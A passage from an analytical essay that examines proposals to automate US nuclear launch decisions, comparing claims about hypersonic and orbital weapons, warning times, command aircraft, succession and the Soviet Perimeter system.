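Senator Roger Wicker reported the committee's bill to the full Senate on June 15 as *S. 4784* (2026). A vote to begin debating it failed on July 14, 50 to 46. Democrats opposed starting the debate, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited military action against Iran and the overall level of spending. Eight days later, the House passed its own version by 219 votes to 206 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The House version would set up a programme to report and fix AI failures across the department.

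The two chambers still had to agree on one text after the November elections, in which Democrats won control of both for the following year. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over spending and Iran. A nuclear clause could pass unnoticed in such a negotiation, or negotiators could trade it away. The White House usually lobbies for final changes at this stage, and a year earlier it had backed a successful effort to remove a measure on AI chips.

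Negotiators had not published the agreed text by early December 2026. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that they might do so within days. Congress has passed this act every year for half a century, so some version was likely to become law, but it was not yet known whether that version would include the ban on automated launch. The ban was still a committee proposal, and the broader rule was executive policy. Of these measures, only the 2024 statement of policy was already law.

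### Shanahan's harder problem

By 2025 Shanahan worried more about AI's influence on what a president believes than about a machine with launch authority. He called automation of that authority one of the gravest risks but thought it well understood and "relatively easy to proscribe". A launch order is one identifiable act, so a government can forbid machines to give it and check its own procedures for compliance. AI's influence on a president's beliefs is harder to prohibit because it is spread over many offices and computers, and some of them have no formal connection to nuclear weapons.

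A hypothetical case shows how this could happen without anyone breaking the rule. During a conventional war, an image-recognition program labels some trucks as mobile missile launchers. An intelligence analyst uses a language model to summarize the day's reports, and the summary omits that the labels were uncertain. A second analyst reads the summary alongside a report based on the same images and mistakes the two for independent evidence. Officers then tell the president that an enemy is probably preparing its nuclear forces. People have approved every step, and the president alone will decide, but possibly none of them knows how much of the warning came from one program's uncertain labels.

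Shanahan thinks such errors could spread through connected systems and that automation bias could amplify them. An adversary could make matters worse by feeding the systems false data or circulating a fabricated video of a national leader. He also worries about AI agents, programs that can act across networks without waiting for instructions, because enforcing a list of things they must never do is much harder than directing them to a particular task.

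Within a year, part of what Shanahan feared had become normal military practice, and the neighbouring systems he was writing about were using AI in war. According to MeriTalk, the head of US Central Command said during the 2026 war with Iran that AI tools sifted "vast amounts of data in seconds" for American commanders, and that people remained responsible for decisions on the use of force. This does not show that AI has distorted a nuclear assessment, and Shanahan gives no example of this happening.

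His remedies are also harder to put into a single clause. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants detailed studies of how AI in conventional systems could affect nuclear decisions, as well as exercises and deliberate attempts to make the systems fail. In 2019 he disliked the term "arms control" for AI and preferred norms of behaviour, but by 2025 he accepted that some combined effects might be dangerous enough to justify "outright prohibitions".

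With disclosure, a president would at least know that AI had helped to produce a warning, but not whether the warning was right, and Shanahan concedes that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask. The studies would have to be done before a crisis, so that officers already knew which systems shared data and which apparently separate reports might repeat the same mistake.

He may be too optimistic about the easy part. Seven years after his answer at Georgetown, the United States had a policy that would forbid automatic mode but no settled statute that clearly did so, and the Senate committee's wording still left room to argue about when a president decides. Congress could fix both problems with a sentence of clear law if it had the political will. But legal wording alone could not keep a computer's mistaken label from reaching a president in a report that a human officer had signed.

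## Do new missiles leave a president less time?

Lowther and McGiffin's case for automation depends on their claim that new weapons leave a president less time, which O'Brien denied. Both sides tend to treat three effects of these weapons as one. A missile can arrive sooner. Sensors can detect it later, which leaves the president less time even if the missile flies for hours. The missile can also change course, which makes it harder to predict where it will land but doesn't reduce the president's time.

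Lowther and McGiffin list hypersonic cruise missiles, stealthy cruise missiles, the Avangard glide vehicle and the Poseidon underwater drone. These weapons combine the effects differently, and only the hypersonic cruise missile is clearly much faster than older weapons of its type.

### A six-minute flight

"Hypersonic" means at least five times the speed of sound (Mach 5), or about 1.5 km per second at the altitudes where these cruise missiles fly. A missile at that speed covers 540 km in six minutes. According to *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles* (Wright and Tracy, 2024), engines burning ordinary jet fuels stop producing useful thrust at Mach 7 to 8, so even a very fast missile would cover only about 850 km in that time. The six-minute figure in the 2019 article therefore applies to a missile launched close to its target. For Washington, that would most likely mean a launch from a ship, submarine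 or aircraft off the American coast.

Russia now has a missile fast enough to hit Washington within minutes of launch. Its Zircon reportedly flies about 400 km at Mach 5 to 6, and Russia can fire it from submarines, surface ships and launchers on land. At Mach 5 it would cover that distance in about four and a half minutes. Washington is less than 200 km from the Atlantic, so a submarine could attack it from about 200 km offshore. Wright and Tracy report that Russia may have first used Zircon in early 2024.

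A subsonic cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second would take 27 minutes from the same spot. The Atlantic Council's *The hypersonic imperative* (2025) gives about an hour for a subsonic missile to travel 500 miles and less than ten minutes for a hypersonic one. Zircon therefore shortens an attack from a nearby submarine, but a ballistic missile could be faster still. Wright and Tracy find that manoeuvring warheads on ballistic missiles cover the same distance in less time.

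Faster computers would not help a president much in this case. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026) uses a timeline in which officers report how confident they are in a satellite warning about four minutes after launch. A Zircon could land at almost that moment. If software did the same work in one minute, the president would have three and a half minutes left, and launching a land-based missile would take two of them. There would also be less reason to hurry, because the Zircon threatens the president much more than it threatens the land-based missiles. Its range of 400 km is too short to reach the silos in Montana from the Atlantic.

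Like Lowther and McGiffin, Space Symposium 365's *Strikes in Ukraine Spotlight U.S., European Deficits in Hypersonic Arms Race* uses the figure without making clear that it depends on how close the launcher is. It attributes to RAND the finding that leaders may have as little as six minutes' warning.

### Is a glide vehicle slower than a ballistic missile?

A large rocket carries the Avangard up and releases it, and the vehicle then re-enters the upper atmosphere and glides to its target. Russia put its first Avangard regiment on combat duty in December 2019, and the weapon can reach the continental United States from silos in Russia. The Aerospace Corporation (2021), an American research centre, points out that manoeuvrability, more than speed, distinguishes such weapons from ballistic missiles.

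O'Brien went further, writing that glide vehicles are "actually slower" than a traditional intercontinental missile on a long flight and so would give a president more time. In *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, Tracy and Wright (2021) used a computer model to compare an experimental American glider, the HTV-2, with a ballistic warhead of the same mass on the same rocket, so both left the rocket at essentially the same speed.

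A ballistic warhead on its standard trajectory climbs more than 1,000 km above the Earth, so it travels farther than a glider, but the air slows the glider all the way. In the model, the glider begins to glide ten minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site, at 6.1 km per second. A glider that starts gliding at 6 km per second loses half its speed over 6,000 km.

Ballistic missiles can also take a shorter path. On a "depressed" trajectory, the rocket turns towards the target early and the warhead stays much lower, though still above nearly all the air. This reduces the payload the missile can carry. In Wright and Fetter's example, a missile fired at Washington from the nearest Russian missile field, 7,500 km away, could carry only 80 percent of its usual load.

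| Path over 7,500 km | Altitude | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ballistic trajectory | Up to 1,370 km | 30 minutes |
| Glide vehicle | About 50 km when the glide begins | About 24 minutes |
| Depressed ballistic trajectory | Up to about 300 km | 21 minutes |
| Low orbit | 120 km | 18.5 minutes |

The glide time is a rough calculation from Tracy and Wright's equations, and the other times come from Wright and Fetter. The calculations assume different rockets, so a difference of a minute or two means little.

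O'Brien is right if the glider is compared with a ballistic missile on a depressed trajectory, which was faster at every distance Tracy and Wright modelled. The glider was somewhat faster than a missile on a standard trajectory. Their published results stop at about 8,500 km, but the same equations show the glider taking about 36 minutes to fly 10,000 km. A ballistic missile takes about 35 minutes to fly that far, according to *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026). The glider loses its advantage at that distance because it is near the end of its range and has lost most of its speed. A more powerful rocket that started the glide at 7 km per second would cut the time to under 30 minutes, so O'Brien's claim depends on both the distance and the rocket.

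The standard trajectory is probably the better comparison, because Wright and Fetter found no public evidence that Russia or China has tested a long-range missile on a depressed trajectory. By that comparison, an Avangard similar to the modelled glider could leave a president about six minutes less on the shortest route to Washington, and no less time on the longest routes. Losing six minutes matters, but the president would still have most of the half hour.

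Tracy and Wright state their conclusion more strongly than this, saying hypersonic weapons are "unlikely to meaningfully reduce the time available" to respond. By contrast, RAND's *Hypersonic Missile Nonproliferation* says such weapons "further compress the timelines for a response", but it is describing cruise missiles as well as gliders, and doesn't distinguish between a launch from Russia and one from a few hundred kilometres away. Defense News' *In support of US hypersonic system development* (2021) objects that Tracy and Wright modelled only long-range gliders, which are only part of the Pentagon's hypersonic work. The objection matters for a regional war, but much less for an attack on Washington from Russian territory.

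### What satellites and radars would detect

An Avangard needs a large rocket, so American infrared satellites would detect its launch much as they detect any other intercontinental missile. The glide is harder to detect, but air friction heats the glider until it glows in the infrared. Tracy and Wright calculated that the older Defense Support Program satellites could detect this glow during the first 19 minutes of a glide starting at 6 km per second. The newer Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), whose first satellite launched in 2011, could follow nearly the whole glide.

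Two aerospace engineers, Candler and Leyva (2022), disputed these numbers in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*. They pointed out that Tracy and Wright had tilted the glider at an angle where it could not have stayed in level flight, and they considered the heating formula inaccurate under these conditions. Their more detailed simulation gave an infrared brightness of about 22 kilowatts per steradian (a unit of solid angle) in the band that SBIRS uses, compared with the 370 that Tracy and Wright had calculated. The glider would be too dim for the older satellites, but SBIRS can probably detect anything above 6, so it should still be able to detect the glider.

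In a reply with the same title, Tracy and Wright (2023) accepted much of the new data and said their conclusion about SBIRS still held. They were less sure about gliders that have slowed to near Mach 5. They also cited another team's earlier simulation of the same glider, which gave about 100 kilowatts per steradian in conditions where Candler and Leyva got about 18. Different altitudes explain only part of the gap. All these comparisons rely on outside estimates of what the satellites can detect, but Candler and Leyva agree with Tracy and Wright that SBIRS should be able to follow a fast glider.

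Ground radar detects a low-flying glider later than a ballistic warhead, because the curve of the Earth hides the glider until it is within a few hundred kilometres. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Hypersonic Weapons Primer* (2019) quotes a RAND calculation for weapons with a range of 3,000 km, in which a ground radar would detect the ballistic warhead about 12 minutes before impact and the glider about six. Those six minutes, which are easy to confuse with the six-minute flight of a cruise missile, would be the whole warning only for a country that had no satellites.

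Satellites can warn of an attack, but under current doctrine, as Wright and Fetter describe it, the president can launch the silo-based missiles on warning only if radar has detected the attack too. Radar can confirm an ordinary intercontinental attack about 20 minutes before impact. It might confirm a glider attack only a few minutes before impact, unless the glider passed close to one of the radars farther north. Until radar confirmed the attack, the president could use the satellite warning to review the options or leave Washington.

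Late confirmation of a glider could therefore reduce the president's decision time more than the glider's speed would. AI could not recover that time, because no software can make a radar detect something below its horizon, and Lowther and McGiffin's 2024 design still requires two kinds of sensor to agree.

In February 2024 the United States launched six satellites designed to track missiles and gliders from low orbit. Such satellites could follow a dim glider better than SBIRS, whose satellites are much farther away. But they also use infrared sensors, so they would not provide the independent confirmation that radar does. To confirm an attack earlier, the United States would have to put suitable radars on aircraft or in orbit, or relax the confirmation rule and accept a greater risk of acting on a false warning.

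### Predicting the target

Lowther and McGiffin write that a glide vehicle can disguise its target until "the last few seconds of flight". Early in the glide, it could turn towards many places, but turning reduces its speed and range, and it can reach fewer targets as it slows. Tracy and Wright calculated that by the time SBIRS might lose track of it, the glider could travel at most another 400 km forward or 200 km to the side. At that point, several minutes before impact, its possible targets would lie within an area about the size of Pennsylvania.

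O'Brien argues that a president would still know roughly how many weapons were coming and could judge the scale of the attack from that. This is a reasonable answer for a person, who can decide to wait or respond cautiously, but it is less helpful for the automatic mode of the 2024 design, which has to match an attack to a stored scenario. Washington and the naval base at Norfolk are about 230 km apart, so both could be within a glider's reach when satellites lost track of it. If the president had chosen a limited response to an attack on a naval base and an all-out response to one on the capital, the system would have to wait until the last minutes or select a response without knowing the target. Avangard is one of Lowther and McGiffin's main reasons for an automated system, but its unpredictable path would make it harder for such a system to select the right response.

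### Slow weapons that may arrive unseen

A stealthy cruise missile is slow, taking 67 minutes to fly 1,000 km at 250 metres per second, but it can be hard to detect. Its engine produces too little heat at launch for satellites to detect easily, and it can fly low and approach from an unexpected direction. A radar on a 20-metre mast could detect a missile flying 50 metres above flat ground only from about 50 km away. The missile would then be just over three minutes from its target, and a stealthy one might get closer before being detected.

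Lowther and McGiffin worry that Russia would use such missiles to destroy important parts of NC3 before the main attack. O'Brien answers that Soviet submarines could have attacked Washington with cruise missiles, perhaps dozens of them, decades ago. That is a good argument that the threat isn't new, but it could still be serious. O'Brien acknowledges that one could argue Washington "was, is, and will remain vulnerable".

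He also mentions JLENS, a failed American project to lift radars on tethered balloons. The idea was sound, because a radar 3 km up could detect the same low-flying missile about 250 km away, nearly 17 minutes before impact. Against this weapon, raising the radar would gain far more time than speeding up the computer or the decision.

Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with intercontinental range, is slower still. At 100 km per hour, fast for anything under water, it would take 50 hours to travel 5,000 km. Infrared satellites would have no rocket to detect, so it might arrive without warning. But it can attack only targets on or near the coast. O'Brien points out that it could not reach Strategic Command in Nebraska and would be unlikely to get close enough to Washington to threaten the leadership. It could destroy a submarine base, but not the submarines already at sea. It could devastate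 coastal cities, but it has little effect on how long a president has to decide.

### Submarine missiles and orbital weapons

Ballistic missiles fired from submarines could already give a president less time than an Avangard launched from Russia. In March 2005, the United States tested a Trident submarine missile on a low trajectory, and it reportedly flew 2,200 km in 11 to 12 minutes. A Russian submarine missile fired from that distance or closer could take a similar time if it could fly a similar trajectory. Wright and Fetter note that coming close to the American coast would expose the submarine to anti-submarine forces. A submarine carrying Zircon missiles would face the same risk and would have to come much closer.

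China tested a different route in 2021. It put an object into orbit that reportedly circled the Earth and released a glide vehicle, which dived towards a target on the ground. Some analysts doubt that it was a true glide vehicle. The test revived interest in fractional orbital bombardment, in which a weapon enters orbit but leaves it before completing a full circle. The Soviet Union deployed such a system in 1968 and began dismantling it in 1982. Wright and Fetter write that no country has deployed one since the 1980s.

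In Wright and Fetter's example of an attack from Russia, an orbital weapon would reach Washington in 18.5 minutes. The president would be alerted about 10 minutes before the explosion, instead of about 20. Radar would confirm the attack about 15 minutes into a 20-minute flight. Launching a land-based missile would take two minutes, leaving three minutes for a decision based on confirmed warning. The attacking missile could carry only a third to a half of its usual weight in warheads. Wright and Fetter still expect that the United States could respond in time.

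They take a disguised attack more seriously. An attacker could launch the weapons on an ordinary space rocket, from a known space centre, into an orbit that earlier satellites had used. American officers would probably classify it as a satellite launch. The warning would begin only when the weapons fired their motors to leave orbit. One rocket from Russia or China could carry enough warheads to aim two at each of five command targets, four in or near Washington and one at Omaha. The warning would then be eight or nine minutes. Two rockets launched several hours apart could reduce it to about four minutes.

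Such an attack would be difficult to arrange. Countries normally publish a notice two or three days before a space launch, so an attacker could not improvise a launch in a crisis without arousing suspicion. The warheads would also absorb 1.6 to 2 times as much heat per unit area as on a standard trajectory, so a country might want to test them first. The United States would probably detect the tests. Wright and Fetter expect an adversary to try this only if it already believed that an American nuclear strike was coming.

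Lowther and McGiffin did not mention orbital weapons in 2019, but a disguised orbital attack supports their claim better than any of the four weapons they named. Faster software might recognize such an attack sooner. But to respond before impact, an automatic system would have to classify a short engine burn in orbit as the start of a nuclear war within minutes, and satellites also fire their engines for ordinary orbit changes.

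### The part of the claim that survives

| Weapon | Does it arrive sooner? | Do sensors detect it later? | Is its target harder to predict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic cruise missile | Yes, compared with older cruise missiles | Not necessarily, since it flies at around 20 km | Yes |
| Avangard | By a few minutes at some distances | Yes for radar, mostly no for satellites | Yes |
| Stealthy cruise missile | No | Yes | Yes |
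| Poseidon | No, it is far slower | Probably | Yes, but only among coastal targets |
| Disguised orbital weapon | Not necessarily | Yes, since it looks like a satellite | Yes, until it leaves orbit |

Lowther and McGiffin are right that a president could have less usable warning than during the Cold War, but they exaggerate how much of the loss comes from missile speed. Much of it comes from late detection and confirmation, which are stronger reasons for better sensors than for a machine that can order a launch. Speed does matter for a hypersonic missile fired from just off the coast. Such a missile, like a disguised orbital attack, would mainly threaten the people who give the launch order, so how much the lost minutes matter depends on whether anyone could still order retaliation after the attack.

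## Could the United States retaliate after losing its leaders?

Arguing against the 2019 proposal, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said that losing six minutes of warning matters little for deterrence if the United States can be sure of retaliating hours or days after an attack. A country with a secure second strike "can probably absorb some of these variations in speed", he told Field. He thought the government's confidence in its second strike was the main reason it would not build an AI-based system.

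Lowther and McGiffin correctly reply that a second strike means a first strike has already happened, but an automatic launch would not protect people from that first strike either, because American missiles fired on warning cannot stop the ones already in flight. They might destroy weapons the enemy had held back, and fear of them might deter an attack altogether.

To retaliate, the United States needs surviving weapons, a surviving person with the authority to use them, and a working link between the two. Its submarines make it very likely that some weapons would survive. It is much less certain that the person and the link would, and this is where Horowitz's argument is weaker and the case for the proposal is strongest.

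### What a submarine needs before it can launch

The Navy has fourteen Ohio-class missile submarines. Outside analysts usually estimate that eight to ten are at sea at any time, each with around 90 warheads, so even one surviving submarine could do enormous damage.

A captain cannot fire those warheads on his own initiative. According to *Loose Cannons* (Blair 2020), the launch order carries codes that unlock the weapons as well as codes that authenticate it. The unlocking codes make an unauthorized launch much harder, but they also prevent a crew that has lost contact with Washington from retaliating until someone sends the codes, even if the crew is sure the city is gone.

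The order then has to reach a submerged submarine. Seawater blocks most radio signals, but very low frequency signals penetrate tens of metres down, where a submarine can pick them up with a trailing antenna. The Navy normally sends these signals from a few huge transmitters on land, which an enemy could easily find and destroy.

The backup is a fleet of sixteen E-6B Mercury aircraft, based on the Boeing 707 airliner. An E-6B unreels an antenna five miles long to reach submerged submarines (Trevithick, 2026, *Navy's New 'Doomsday Plane' Delayed*). The Navy calls this mission TACAMO, for "Take Charge and Move Out". A submarine can listen without revealing its position, but replying could give it away, so the aircraft crew may never know whether the order arrived. In a second mission, nicknamed Looking Glass, the same aircraft relay orders to bombers and can launch Minuteman missiles from the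 air.

### Who would give the order?

If the president dies, the vice president takes over, followed by the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the members of the cabinet in a fixed order. The legal problem is harder if the president is missing or unconscious. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the vice president can take over if he and a majority of the cabinet declare in writing that the president is unable to serve. After an attack on Washington, a majority of the cabinet might not be alive to sign the declaration.

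If the highest surviving successor were the secretary of agriculture, who was visiting a farm in Iowa, officers would have to find her, establish that everyone ahead of her was dead, connect her to a command post and explain the options. The communication links might fail while they did this, but if they rushed, they might take orders from someone who was not the president.

The United States had trouble with a much simpler case in 1981, when a gunman shot President Reagan but Washington was intact and nobody was attacking the country. FBI agents took away Reagan's nuclear code card along with his clothes. Vice President Bush was on an aircraft without a secure voice link to the White House, and Secretary of State Alexander Haig wrongly told reporters that he was next in line after Bush.

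A successor's best chance of taking command might be to reach an E-4B, a converted Boeing 747 that serves as a flying command post. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *E-4 National Airborne Operations Center* gives its normal endurance as 12 hours, or 72 with refuelling in flight. The Air Force has four E-4Bs, each of which can carry a crew and staff of up to 110 and is protected against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion.

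The E-4Bs are based at Offutt Air Force Base near Omaha, which is also the headquarters of Strategic Command. The disguised orbital attack that Wright and Fetter describe would hit Omaha as well as Washington, with nine minutes' warning at most. From 1961 to 1990 the United States kept a Looking Glass aircraft in the air at all times, so an attack like this could not have caught every command post on the ground. It now relies mostly on aircraft waiting at their bases. Unless an E-4B was already flying or away from Omaha, its crew would need most of the warning time to take off and get clear.

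Horowitz's argument leaves this out. Submarines don't need those minutes, but the people and aircraft that would send them their orders might.

### Which gaps do official and expert sources admit?

In 2019, Hayes and colleagues summarized discussions among fifty specialists, who agreed that American NC3 urgently needed attention. The specialists heard that some of its capabilities had "atrophied and even failed" by 2010, although confidence and morale had since recovered. Some also thought outsiders would be shocked by how little anyone could model how NC3 would perform and how it might fail.

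That partly supports Lowther and McGiffin. In War on the Rocks in 2024, they asked whether the system would let a president make a timely and accurate decision to retaliate, and answered, "We do not know." That uncertainty does not mean retaliation would fail. An enemy planning a decapitation strike on the United States would know even less about the system, and its own survival would depend on every link failing.

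The ageing aircraft are a better documented problem:

| Current aircraft | Job | Replacement | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 E-6Bs | Relay orders to submarines | 31 E-130Js | Production decision now expected in April 2029 |
| The same E-6Bs | Command bombers and launch silo-based missiles | "Looking Glass-Next" | Very early stage; number of aircraft undecided |
| 4 E-4Bs | Flying command post | E-4C | First flight in August 2025; deliveries through 2036 |
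| 2 VC-25As ("Air Force One") | Carry the president | 2 VC-25Bs | Expected in mid-2028 and mid-2029 |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the Navy has delayed the E-130J's production decision by about a year. The Navy had given Northrop Grumman a $3.5 billion contract to fit the E-130J's equipment to a C-130, a transport aircraft with four propeller engines. Contractors were still trying to make that equipment light enough for the aircraft. The programme's managers told GAO that they were still on track to replace the E-6B, but GAO said they had supplied no documents to support their claims about how they were developing the aircraft.

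The Navy doesn't expect to begin the E-130J's main operational tests before June 2033, according to TWZ's *Navy ‘Doomsday Plane’ Fleet To Almost Double In Size With New E-130Js*. It plans to keep the E-6Bs until the new aircraft replace them, but the E-6Bs are getting harder to maintain. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said in August 2026 that he had "full confidence" in the military's ability to sustain the existing capability until its replacement arrived.

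The flying command posts could be harder to keep available. Air & Space Forces Magazine estimates that the E-4B airframes will last until about 2033, but the last E-4Cs may not arrive until 2036. If deliveries slip, the Air Force might have to fly the old aircraft for longer or manage with fewer. The sources also differ on whether an E-4B could fill in for the E-6B. The magazine says the E-4B can perform the Looking Glass mission, whereas Trevithick writes that it cannot order Minuteman launches from the air. Both could be right if the E-4B can command the Minuteman force but lacks the equipment to launch the missiles itself.

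The United States relies heavily on a few old aircraft, and replacing them is taking longer than planned. These delays don't mean that it can't retaliate today.

### What would an automatic order add?

An automatic system could send its order while communications still worked. In the attack on Washington and Omaha, submarines could receive a launch message through the ordinary network before the warheads landed, without anyone having to find a surviving successor to the president, such as the secretary of agriculture. None of the human alternatives can fully match this.

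But the system could gain that advantage only by acting on a warning. If it acted only after detecting nuclear explosions, as the Soviet Perimeter system reportedly did, it would need the surviving "thin line" of communications as much as a human successor would. A submarine could not receive an automated order if every transmitter and relay aircraft had been destroyed.

The United States could also use the warning time for reversible steps. Officers could order the command and relay aircraft to take off, move the vice president away from Washington and open a line to other successors. If the alarm proved false, the aircraft would land. Software that recognized an attack a minute sooner would help with all these steps, and a mistake would waste some fuel rather than start a nuclear war. The main danger is that in a crisis an enemy might see the take-offs as preparation for an American strike.

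Communications also have to keep working after the first launch order. Lowther and McGiffin say that NC3 must be able to end a nuclear war as well as authorize retaliation. A machine that sends one launch order would still leave the country without a leader to negotiate a ceasefire or tell the remaining submarines to stop.

### Keeping a living leader in contact

The alternatives to automation that O'Brien calls "affordable, well understood" are well understood, but some are expensive. The 31 E-130Js would cost about $22.7 billion at the Pentagon's estimate of $732.8 million each, including development. The contract for the E-4C is worth another $13 billion. But the United States has already decided to buy both, so an automatic system should be compared with whatever the country would have to add to these plans.

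One addition would be to keep a command post in the air at all times. With 12-hour flights, this would take two sorties a day, or 730 a year, shared among four E-4Bs that are already near the end of their service lives. Flying one only in a crisis would be easier but would not help against a surprise attack. The larger E-130J fleet could make continuous flights more practical for relaying orders. TWZ points out that the E-130J will fly slower and lower than the E-6B but will be able to use smaller airfields. An enemy would then have more places to attack.

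O'Brien also wants the next Air Force One to be able to refuel in flight. The current aircraft can, but the Air Force left this capability out of the replacement to save money. Refuelling would give the president more time to learn what had happened and decide on a response, but only if the president survived long enough to take off.

Adding in-flight refuelling now would mean redesigning aircraft that Boeing is delivering almost three years behind the baseline schedule. The testing period is already compressed, which programme officials told GAO was the biggest remaining risk. The Air Force also plans to upgrade the communications after delivery, which might improve a president's ability to command more than extra fuel would.

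### Orders written in advance

The British letters of last resort solve a different problem by telling submarine captains what to do if nobody in the government survives. The prime minister's instructions remain secret, and the Navy destroys the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office. The options are reportedly to retaliate, not to retaliate, to let the captain decide, or to place the submarine under an ally's command.

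Copying the letters would be harder than O'Brien's brief suggestion implies. British crews can launch without an unlocking code from London, but American crews need codes from outside. The Navy would have to put the codes on board or find another way to release them after an attack, and either change would make an unauthorized launch easier. The letters would also share a problem with automatic mode, since a captain might follow a dead president's instructions while a living successor wanted something else.

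Pre-delegation would leave the decision to someone who could look at what had happened. President Eisenhower approved such a policy in 1957, and in 1959 his administration sent instructions to senior commanders. Declassified versions show that the commanders could order nuclear retaliation for an attack on the United States if there was no time to get a decision from the president or a successor. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate who couldn't reach the president might start a nuclear war in response to a large Soviet military action.

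Later records show that until October 1968, the plans called for an all-out nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if an attack killed the president or left him out of contact. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and even if only one country was responsible. President Johnson then approved changes that allowed a limited response and ruled out answering a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

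A president's stored choices in the 2024 design could contain mistakes like the ones in those plans, which might go unnoticed until a crisis. Senior officials had plenty of time to think when they wrote the plans, but still included instructions that could have killed tens of millions of people in a country that had not attacked. A general with pre-delegated authority could refuse to attack China if the missiles had come from Russia, but a machine in automatic mode could avoid that attack only if someone had anticipated the case.

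### Mobile missiles and the other choices compared

Moving missiles around by road or rail would protect the weapons but not the leaders who order their launch. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* argues that the United States must be able to launch its silo-based missiles under attack, partly so that they are not destroyed on the ground. Mobile missiles would not need to launch so quickly, but they would still need an order, so they would not help if the whole chain of command were gone.

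Mobile missiles would also be expensive. The United States worked on road-mobile and rail-mobile missiles in the 1980s and cancelled them as the Cold War ended. The Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman, is meant for silos and is already badly delayed and over budget, mainly because of its infrastructure, according to Trevithick. A mobile force would need new vehicles, bases and guards, and the public might object to nuclear weapons on ordinary roads.

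| Measure | Gap it closes | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command posts in the air | Loss of command centres on the ground | $13 billion E-4C contract, plus more flying | An enemy mistakes take-offs for preparation to attack |
| Relay aircraft | Loss of transmitters on land | About $22.7 billion for 31 E-130Js | Old aircraft wear out before new ones arrive |
| Air Force One that can refuel | A president in the air has too little time | A redesign and probably more delay | Little nuclear risk, but little help in a surprise attack |
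| Letters of last resort | Nobody with authority survives | Little for the letters, more for new code arrangements | Unauthorized launch, or an order that no longer fits |
| Pre-delegation | Nobody can reach the president or a successor | Little | A commander misjudges the situation or exceeds the authority |
| Mobile missiles | Loss of missiles in silos | High | Accidents, theft or sabotage outside fixed bases |
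| Automatic mode | Nobody can decide in time | Unknown | A false alarm starts a nuclear war |

Survivable aircraft combined with narrow pre-delegation would close most of the gap that Lowther and McGiffin identify. The president could give launch authority to only a few senior officers in separate places, and allow them to use it only after confirmed nuclear explosions on American territory and a serious attempt to reach every successor. This would still carry some danger of misuse, and it would fail if the attack killed all of those officers. But an enemy could not count on killing them all, especially if it didn't know who or where they were.

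### Could AI make the submarines easier to find?

All of these measures except mobile missiles assume that submarines or other forces survive to receive an order. Shanahan warns that if an enemy's AI could reliably locate submarines at sea, a country might become less confident that it could retaliate. Both sides would then have more reason to strike first in a crisis. He thinks the danger would be worse if countries combined this tracking with automated decisions or launches.

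Soviet missile submarines were vulnerable for much of the Cold War because American attack submarines followed them from port and throughout their patrols, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Is America buying nuclear weapons to win a war* (2024). The article suggests that unmanned vessels, such as DARPA's Sea Hunter, could make submarines easier to find. A navy could use many of them to search more water than its crewed ships can, and AI could help pick out faint submarine noise from the background.

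Shanahan's warning is about what might happen, however, and no public evidence shows that any country can continuously track the American submarines on patrol. A brief detection quickly loses its value. A day later, a submarine moving at a quiet five knots could be anywhere within 222 km of where it was detected, an area of about 155,000 square km, roughly the size of the state of Georgia. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to know where every submarine was at about the same time. If eight were at sea and the attacker had an independent 90 percent chance of locating each one, it would have only a 43 percent chance of locating them all.

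The submarines' chances of being found might not be independent, because a new technique that found one could find the others too. A navy that had learned to follow American submarines would try to hide that ability, so the lack of public evidence for it is reassuring but not conclusive.

If submarine tracking did become reliable, an automatic system would be a poor remedy. An enemy could sink submarines with torpedoes, and without a missile launch for the satellites to detect, nothing would trigger automatic mode. The United States would do better to make its submarines quieter, protect them from pursuers and make more of its other weapons hard to find.

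## What the Soviet Perimeter system did

The Soviet Union also feared that an attack could kill everyone able to order retaliation, and in the 1980s it built Perimeter to deal with that danger. Lowther and McGiffin cite Perimeter as a precedent. Their critics cite it too, but the descriptions differ:

| Description | What sets the system off | Who or what launches |
|---|---|---|
| Lowther and McGiffin, 2019 | An order from the leadership to switch it on | The system, automatically |
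| Lowther and McGiffin in War on the Rocks, 2024 | Loss of contact between the leadership and the forces | The system, using command rockets |
| Field | Loss of the military leadership and signs of a nuclear explosion | Three officers in a bunker, using command rockets |
| CSIS essay | Nuclear explosions and loss of contact with the leadership | Lower-level officers who receive the authority to launch |

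In every detailed account of Perimeter, the system has to detect nuclear explosions as well as lose contact with Moscow before it can launch. The 2024 description leaves out the explosions. A system that launched whenever it lost contact could start a war because of a power failure.

### Was it automatic?

The name "Dead Hand" causes some of the confusion, because people have used it both for Perimeter and for a fully automatic system that Soviet leaders considered. The journalist David Hoffman distinguished the two in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, which Lowther and McGiffin cited in 2019. The Independent's review, *The Dead Hand by David E Hoffman*, quotes his description of the automatic version, in which computers would "order the retaliation without human control". The Soviet leadership dropped that plan and in 1985 introduced Perimeter, which relied on "relatively junior duty officers"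 in underground bunkers.

Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from Colonel Valery Yarynich, a Soviet communications specialist who took over the troubled project in 1984 and got it working. Hoffman writes in an obituary for West Hawaii Today (2012) that Yarynich later shared key details with Bruce Blair, who made the system public in a newspaper article, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993). Yarynich also explained it to the journalist Nicholas Thompson for *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russia's nuclear forces, uses a book by Yarynich for several of the steps he describes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025).

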